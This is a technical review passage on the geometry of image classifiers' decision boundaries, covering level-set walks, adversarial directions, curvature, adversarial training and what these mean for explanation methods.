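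The walk took 339 seconds for one digit. In the same time, a simple search by random changes produced up to 36,000 images, but all but 19 of them, on average, were close to a single flat colour. None of SiMEC's 1,000 images were, although an image that isn't close to a flat colour may still show nothing recognisable.

Turning embeddings back into pictures or sentences weakens the guarantee that the classifier's output stays constant. Benfenati and colleagues first limit the embeddings to the range found in real data, then decode them. Some sentences decoded from SiMEC walks still received a different label, even though the output had stayed constant for the embeddings.

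They also derive a heatmap that scores the importance of each patch or word by the largest eigenvalue for its embedding. On sentences where people had marked the words that made the sentence hateful or offensive, the heatmap's similarity to those marks was 0.707, practically the same as the 0.700 of an established method for transformers. For images they give only examples. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix on a vision transformer's features, where large values mark directions to which the task is sensitive.

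These eigenvalues measure sensitivity at the input itself, so in the two-pixel example they would give $x_2$ zero importance, as the gradient does.

### What an unchanged confidence shows about one prediction

A walk at constant confidence finds changes that together have no effect on the prediction, though each may have an effect on its own. In the three-pixel example, starting from the image $(0.5, 1, 1)$, brightening $a$ by 0.1 and darkening $b$ by 0.3 leaves the score at 0.5, although either change alone would move it by 0.3. Only pixel $c$ can change by itself without affecting the score.

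The same thing happens on a larger scale when the goose becomes a terrier. Replacing the goose lowers the confidence, and the faint pattern raises it again. The network therefore uses the goose even though the walk replaces it, so the features that change along the walk aren't all ones that the network ignores.

Benfenati and colleagues allow most of the image to be frozen, which prevents a change in one place from cancelling a change in another. But an adversarial pattern could still form inside the unfrozen patches. Testing one change that a person can name is safer. For example, Benfenati and Marta suggest finding out how far a medical image can be over- or underexposed without affecting its classification, and a positive result would be easy to understand.

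A pixel may matter even if changing it alone has no effect. In the two-pixel example, $x_2$ can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the score of 0.5, but only while $x_1$ stays as it is. Once $x_1$ is black, the label depends on $x_2$.

A longer walk can reveal the role of $x_2$. Once $x_2$ has brightened to 1, $x_1$ can fade to 0, and the score stays at 0.5 throughout. The level set consists of two edges of the square of possible images, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the walk has to turn the corner where they meet. The version of SiMEC for ReLU networks would stop at that corner because $G$ is discontinuous there.

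Requiring constant confidence also hides some changes that leave the label alone, such as blackening $x_1$ in the original image.

### One connected region with many different objects

Balasubramanian and colleagues took photographs of a goose, a Scottish terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver, and altered each one to look like each of the others while the network kept its confidence in the original class. The region of images that the network confidently classifies as "goose" therefore contains near copies of the other four photographs. Work on overinterpretation showed that a network can be confident when an image has no recognisable object, and here it is confident when the image shows a different object. These blind spots are not isolated flaws, because straight paths of high-confidence images connect them to the original goose photograph. Exploring the region therefore cannot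 reveal what the network counts as a goose.

Connected regions of high confidence seem to be common. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took two photographs of jackfruit and found the point on the straight line between them where the network was least confident. Changing that mixture by a few percent of the brightness range restored the confidence. Two straight lines meeting at the corrected mixture then joined the photographs at a confidence of about 99.9% or more. The same procedure, with several rounds of correction, joined a golf ball to a revolver that an attack had altered so that the network classified it as a golf ball. A bent path can therefore avoid the gap that Balasubramanian and colleagues found on the straight line to ordinary adversarial examples.

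In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) studied surfaces rather than paths. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of images that also have that label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, which suggests that the regions have no holes at the resolution tested. Confidence can still vary across a surface, and the images on it need not look natural.

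Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that any two inputs with the same prediction are connected, even in an untrained network, because the space has so many dimensions. If so, we can't infer anything about what a network has learned from the fact that two images are connected, but we may be able to from how easily they can be connected. On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in random ones. They had to adjust the random networks' scores so that more than one class appeared. The search reached its limit before filling the other 643 loops, which does not prove that they surround a hole.

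### Are the blind spots too unlike the training data to matter?

Vrabel and colleagues describe blind spots as pathological images from outside the network's training distribution. On this view, the network's confidence in them means little, and a region restricted to natural photographs might still contain only images of geese.

Images halfway along a straight line between a goose and a dog look like double exposures, and the training data probably contains few such images. Benfenati and Marta saw the same problem of leaving the training data in two dimensions. SiMEC followed the true level curve inside the square that held the training data but quickly drifted away from it outside. They recommend stopping at the edge of the square or moving the point back inside, though moving it back can change the output.

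The final blind spots are harder to dismiss as unnatural, because they lie within about two brightness levels of a real photograph. Calling them unnatural because the network gets them wrong would be circular, so an independent test is needed. Vrabel and colleagues offer a possible test based on the lowest confidence along the line between two images. This was typically about 0.17 between two photographs of the same class, but about 0.0025 between a photograph and an adversarial image. A detector based on such lines classified 94% of examples correctly for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but only 70% for a simpler attack.

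The detector was not run on blind spots. Level Set Traversal produces images whose class confidence does not drop along the line to their source image, but the detector uses the line to a fixed reference photograph, where confidence could still drop.

Restricting the walk to natural images would also require a model of natural images, such as a generator, which would add its own changes. Requiring images to be natural would also count against deleting parts of an image by replacing them with black or grey pixels.

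The restriction also would not solve the problem with the second pixel. Photographs of one goldfinch and of two are both ordinary. If the network is equally confident in both, a walk between them shows that the second bird can disappear without changing the confidence, but the network may still depend on that bird when a branch hides the first.

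## Measured shapes of decision boundaries and what the methods assume

The methods described so far rely on one or more of four assumptions about the classifier's geometry:

- **One nearby boundary point can stand for the decision.** Flip points and BSM depend on this.
- **The boundary is nearly flat around that point.** Vlassopoulos and colleagues need this for their linear model, and so does anyone who uses the gradient at the image in place of the boundary normal.
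- **Distance in pixel values measures how different two images are.** Otherwise there is nothing special about the nearest boundary point.
- **The classifier treats the images along a path much as it treats photographs.** Attack paths, deletion paths and Level Set Traversal all need this.

Most of the measurements that bear on these assumptions come from CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 brightness values each.

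### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest displacement that changes an image's label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on. If $i$ is the correct class, the displacement number $m$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \mu\,\lVert \delta_m \rVert, \qquad L = -\log p_i$$

The first term falls as the network's confidence in class $i$ falls, and the second keeps the displacement short. The program sets the weight $\mu$ by binary search. The solver must also make another class score highest, keep every pixel within its valid range, and keep $\delta_m$ orthogonal to all earlier displacements.

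The search covered 100 test images, ten from each class, and found 50 directions for each image. The experiments used two network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a first or tenth displacement within a given length. The counts follow from the accuracies the paper reports for ResNet-50.

| Length | Standard, first | Standard, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
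|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For 89 images, the standard network's decision boundary lay within a distance of 0.25 along the tenth direction. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about one brightness level out of 256. The distances grew slowly up to the fiftieth direction, and for the standard network the changes became visible only beyond that.

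Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of these directions for each image and usually met the boundary at a similar distance, although it was sometimes much farther away. They left out mixtures that met the boundary outside the valid pixel range, which at worst removed about 60% of the mixtures for the standard network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. Leaving them out may make the boundary look closer than it is, since longer displacements are more likely to leave the range.

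They conclude that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large subspaces. "Large" is relative, because 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. The result is also weaker for handwritten digits, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Most pixels in those images are already close to black or white, which leaves little room to change them.

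Fifty directions are too many for a flat boundary, because a step at right angles to the boundary's normal never reaches the boundary. If each of the nine rival classes had one flat boundary, and pixel values could vary freely, an exact search would find at most nine directions. The real boundary must therefore bend or consist of many pieces. Listing the closest flip point for each rival class would also miss some directions, because at least one class must account for six or more of the 50.

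### What is left of the nearest point

If the score in the two-pixel example is changed to $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$, the class requires both pixels to exceed 0.5. The boundary point nearest to the image $(1, 0.9)$ is $(1, 0.5)$, which is reached by darkening only $x_2$ by 0.4. Darkening only $x_1$, which is a move at right angles to the first, reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.5. An explanation based on the nearest point would leave out $x_1$, although the class depends on it just as much.

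On CIFAR-10, dozens of other points are also almost as close as the nearest one, so a slightly different search or distance measure could select another point. The length of the shortest displacement still measures how small a change can alter the label. The displacement is an example of such a change, but it does not give a complete account of what the label depends on.

A map of which pixels the displacement changes might be more stable than the displacement itself. Two displacements at right angles can change the same pixels, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ do. If all 50 displacements for a photograph were concentrated on the bird's head, that would be reasonable evidence that the head matters. Paiton and colleagues did not test for such overlap, but anyone who explains a prediction by its nearest boundary point could.

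Part of the displacement may not depend on the image. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the directions in which the boundary was most curved near 100 training images and extracted 200 directions that these images had in common. For LeNet, a small early image network, the part of an adversarial displacement that lay in these shared directions was 0.64 times as long as the whole displacement. For random noise the figure was 0.25. The 200 directions contain about 41% of the adversarial displacement's squared length, although they make up less than 7% of the dimensions of the space. The strongest of them look like small striped patches. A large share of the displacement therefore reflects a general weakness of the network and would look similar for an image of a ship or a frog.

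### Measuring curvature

Curvature describes how quickly the boundary normal turns as one moves along the boundary. A plane has a curvature of 0, and a sphere of radius $r$ has a curvature of $1/r$ in every direction. For the boundary between the image's class $i$ and another class $j$, let $F = f_i - f_j$ and let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. In a direction $v$ of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

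$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top H\, v}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert}$$

With this sign convention, a positive value means the boundary bends around the image, and a negative value means it bends away. In the two-pixel example, the boundary bends away because its corner points towards the image. Replacing the maximum with the minimum makes the boundary bend around the image.

The curvature varies with direction. A matrix called the shape operator describes the curvature in every direction at one boundary point. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. A boundary point in CIFAR-10's space has 3,071 principal curvatures, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the space of 3,072 brightness values. To calculate them, Paiton and colleagues express one coordinate of the boundary near the point as a function of the other 3,071. They can also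 restrict the shape operator to a smaller set of directions, such as those their search found.

Fawzi and colleagues had earlier measured principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for LeNet and another small network. Most were close to zero, and the boundary curved strongly in only a few directions. The common view that decision boundaries are nearly flat comes from this result.

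Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 images and ten boundary directions per image. They found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point, so the boundary is saddle-shaped there. The boundary was also notably more curved within the directions found by their search than within random directions. This agrees with the earlier result but changes its implication for explanation methods. A random step along the boundary would meet little curvature, but these methods move in the directions that change the label soonest, where the boundary bends most.

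The two papers differ on how to calculate curvature. Paiton and colleagues tested older formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known, and found large errors. For the formula by Poole and colleagues, the average error is exactly what one extra zero among otherwise correct curvatures would produce, so it is harmless in practice. The formula that Fawzi and colleagues print is more doubtful, because it removes the direction of the normal, as intended, only if the gradient has length 1. The finding that most directions are nearly flat probably still holds, since an error in one direction cannot make thousands of others appear flat, but the exact values are less certain.

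Both papers also report that the boundary near natural images tends towards negative curvature. Fawzi and colleagues found that the average curvature has the opposite sign near adversarial examples, and used this to detect them with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet. However, their text gives the average near natural images as negative, while their table gives it as positive for 97% of the images with LeNet. The two kinds of image clearly differ, but the paper is inconsistent about which has which sign.

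Some of the bias may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest the image. If the boundary bent around the image more tightly than a sphere centred on the image and passing through that point, some other boundary point would be closer. This limits how positive the curvature can be at the nearest point, but not how negative.

### Smooth networks and ReLU networks

Paiton and colleagues needed second derivatives to measure curvature, so they used networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. A ReLU network bends only at the creases between linear regions, so its second derivatives are zero within the regions and do not exist at the creases. Wang and colleagues state their theory of boundary attribution for ReLU networks, so the measured curvatures do not carry over directly. Switching to ELU had little effect on accuracy, with or without attacks, so the overall shape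 is plausibly similar. Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart, which captures the creases in between. They measured the curvature of the loss, $-\log p_i$, at 100 test images before and after a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples, and found that the extra training strongly reduced it.

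Softmax makes the loss curved even when the decision boundary is flat, so the loss and the boundary can have different curvatures. In the linear three-pixel example, the boundary is a plane, but the loss has a curvature of about 1.05 along the gradient at $(1,1,1)$.

Their comparison of attacks is better evidence, and it quantifies Wang and colleagues' point that the gradient at the image often leads in the wrong direction. One attack takes a single step along the signs of that gradient, and another takes 20 steps, recalculating the gradient each time. Neither was allowed to change any pixel by more than 4 brightness levels.

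| Network | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

Recalculating the gradient makes the attack succeed on almost every image with the original network, but it hardly helps after adversarial training. Softmax cannot explain the difference, because with two classes it changes only the gradient's length.

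### How adversarial training changes the boundary

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, as the table of distances shows, and makes it flatter. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network design or the accuracy did. They checked curvature in the larger of their two designs on only ten images, but found the same pattern. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes flatness as a general property of robust models, not just a by-product of adversarial training, and cites defences that penalise curvature directly.

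Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one such defence by training a network on ordinary images with a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short distance. Under a 20-step attack of up to 8 brightness levels, its accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Flattening alone therefore provides most of the protection of adversarial training, although it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 14 points.

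Adversarial training also changes which classes lie across the boundary. The 50 directions around an image tended to lead to a few classes in the standard ResNet-50, whereas adversarial training spread them more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that how near two classes are depends less on how similar they are in meaning. A robust network may thus have a clearer gradient map even when its nearest boundary is with a class that a person would not consider similar.

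Treating the boundary as flat near the image is a fair approximation for adversarially trained networks. For standard networks, it holds in most directions but fails in the ones that explanation methods follow. Proposition 1, which bounds the difference between the gradient and the boundary normal, is useful for adversarially trained networks but gives little information about standard ones.

### How much boundary lies near the data

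Curvature describes the boundary at single points. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate how much boundary there is in a whole region. They use a result by the mathematician Hermann Weyl about the volume of a thin layer around a surface. For a layer that extends a distance $\varepsilon$ to each side,

$$\text{volume of the layer} \approx 2\varepsilon \times \text{area of the surface}$$

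and the corrections for curvature are negligible if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. To estimate the volume, they draw 100,000 random points from the region, attack each with one signed gradient step of size $\varepsilon$, and count how often the label changes. The number of points needed does not grow with the number of pixels, which makes the method practical for images.

They measured the amount of decision boundary in two regions, one around the training images and one around boundary points between pairs of images from different classes. They varied the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and trained ten networks at each rate. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the amount around the points between classes generally rose with dropout.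 Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

For explanation, these results mainly show that the amount of nearby boundary depends on training choices unrelated to any particular photograph. They cannot show whether an image has one nearby boundary or many, because the volume is a total. The sampled points are also not photographs, since each pixel could vary by up to 0.2 around most training images, which produces heavy noise.

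Straddling ablation paths depend on how steeply confidence changes at the boundary, because they gain most where the change is steepest. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) finds that a network's stretching of tiny differences between inputs need not peak at the boundary. It can even be lowest there, depending on the training objective and on whether it is measured in the hidden layers, the scores or the probabilities. A steep change in a network's output therefore does not reliably mark its boundary.

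### Rating explanations by the shape of the boundary

If the boundary near an image is complicated, a small change in the image can produce a very different explanation. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. Because the boundary twists between them, the main reason according to the gradient is cholesterol for one patient and sodium for the other. The paper's method, GPEC, attaches an uncertainty estimate to such explanations but does not correct them.

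It measures how far apart two boundary points are if one has to travel along the boundary. On a flat boundary this equals the straight-line distance, and on a curved one it is longer. In the two-pixel example, the points $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ are 0.71 apart in a straight line, but the route along the boundary goes around the corner and has a length of 1. With $d(m, m')$ for the length of this route, the similarity of two inputs is, up to scaling,

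$$k(x, x') = \sum_{m,\,m'} w_x(m)\, w_{x'}(m')\, e^{-\lambda\, d(m,m')}, \qquad w_x(m) \propto e^{-\rho \lVert x - m \rVert^2}$$

The sum runs over sampled boundary points, and the points closest to each input get the largest weights. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers this similarity for every pair of inputs.

The similarities go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Here the known values are explanations of other examples. If the boundary is complicated, even nearby examples count as dissimilar, and the uncertainty rises. The model can also include random error from the explanation method itself, such as the error LIME introduces by relying on random samples.

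In their main quantitative test, Hill and colleagues simplified the classifier by penalising large weights and checked whether the uncertainty fell. BayesSHAP and BayesLIME are earlier methods that estimate only the explainer's own error. Each cell gives the average uncertainty with no penalty and with the strongest penalty. The scales differ between methods, so only the relative changes can be compared.

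| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPEC | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.378 → 0.063 | 0.029 → 0.028 |
| BayesSHAP | 0.025 → 0.008 | 0.030 → 0.007 | not run |
| BayesLIME | 2.452 → 0.737 | 2.605 → 0.666 | not run |

GPEC's uncertainty fell by two thirds or more on images of digits and clothing, but so did the uncertainty from the two methods that ignore the boundary. GPEC's advantage was clearer on three tabular datasets, where BayesSHAP's uncertainty stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, the only photographs in the test, GPEC's uncertainty hardly changed. The sampled boundary points may have been too sparse to capture the boundary's shape in 3,072 dimensions, or the penalty may have changed that network very little.

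The test shows that the uncertainty follows the complexity of the model, but not that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong more often, which is what a user would want to know. Once trained, GPEC takes about 13 seconds to explain 100 digits, compared with more than 11 hours for BayesSHAP. Hill and colleagues name boundary sampling as its main limitation, because better sampling takes more computation. The idea is sensible for photographs but has not yet been proven on them.

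### Whether pixel distance means anything

Paiton and colleagues found no fixed length at which a change makes an image ambiguous to people, since the direction of the change also matters. With the adversarially trained network, a ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

The differences between ordinary images also lie in different directions from adversarial displacements. Fawzi and colleagues found that projecting the difference between two random images onto their 200 shared directions left only 0.10 of its length, less than for random noise. Pixel distance treats all directions alike, but photographs vary little in the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

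The boundary is also much closer to the images than the gap between classes requires. Burfitt and colleagues report that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by about 0.22 in at least one value. The attack reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0.2% without changing any value by more than 0.016. An image can therefore be close to the boundary without resembling another class.

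In spaces with many dimensions, random points tend to be about equally far apart, which would make the nearest point barely closer than the rest. Burfitt and colleagues see signs of this in CIFAR-10, where the gap between the largest and smallest distances is about 10 times the smallest. But distances between real images still vary a great deal, since a gap of that size puts the farthest pair about 11 times as far apart as the closest.

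Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the pixel distance from images to the boundary during training. Misclassified images were closer to it on average than correctly classified ones, with both standard and adversarial training. This supports the use of flip-point distance as a sign of error. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even while test accuracy was still improving. Adversarial training largely prevented the decline. Because the average changes during training, a distance of 0.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the distances of other images on the same network.

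Pixel distance works reasonably well for ranking one network's predictions by how easily they change. But explaining a prediction by the smallest change requires a measure of how different two pictures are, and pixel distance does not measure that well.

### Images that the network never saw

The images that a method passes through are usually not photographs, and a confident answer does not show that the network treats them as photographs. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) tested how widely high confidence extends in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* They took a training image of one class and changed it only along a number of random directions, searching for an image that the network would assign to a different class with high confidence.

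The search failed with very few directions but succeeded with more. For every CIFAR-10 class, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions were enough to reach a confidence of 50% on average. Fort and colleagues use this result to estimate each class region's effective dimension. In ordinary space, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane, so the size of the slice needed to hit a region indicates the region's dimension. By this measure, each class region has more than 3,000 dimensions. Natural photographs of frogs cannot fill a region with that many dimensions, so most of the frog region must consist of other images. Better training does not remove the problem, since more accurate and more robust networks had regions of higher dimension.

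Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar result on ImageNet. They altered images of random noise until a network assigned them to the same class as a photograph, such as one of a puma, and always found a path between the two images that stayed within the class.

The network's gradients can also behave differently far from the data. After long training, Burfitt and colleagues found more and more points away from the boundary where the gradient was so small that the computer returned zero. A method that adds up gradients would get zero from those points, regardless of how much the pixels contribute.

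This matters more the further a method moves from the original photograph. BIG stays within a brightness level or two of the photograph, so its images are unusual only in carrying a faint adversarial pattern. Deletion paths pass through pictures that are half missing, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline passes through nearly dark ones, and Level Set Traversal passes through blends of two photographs. For these methods the assumption is unsafe, and the class confidence cannot be used to detect when it fails. Comparing the network's internal activations on these images with those on real photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did for optimised images, would be a more informative check.
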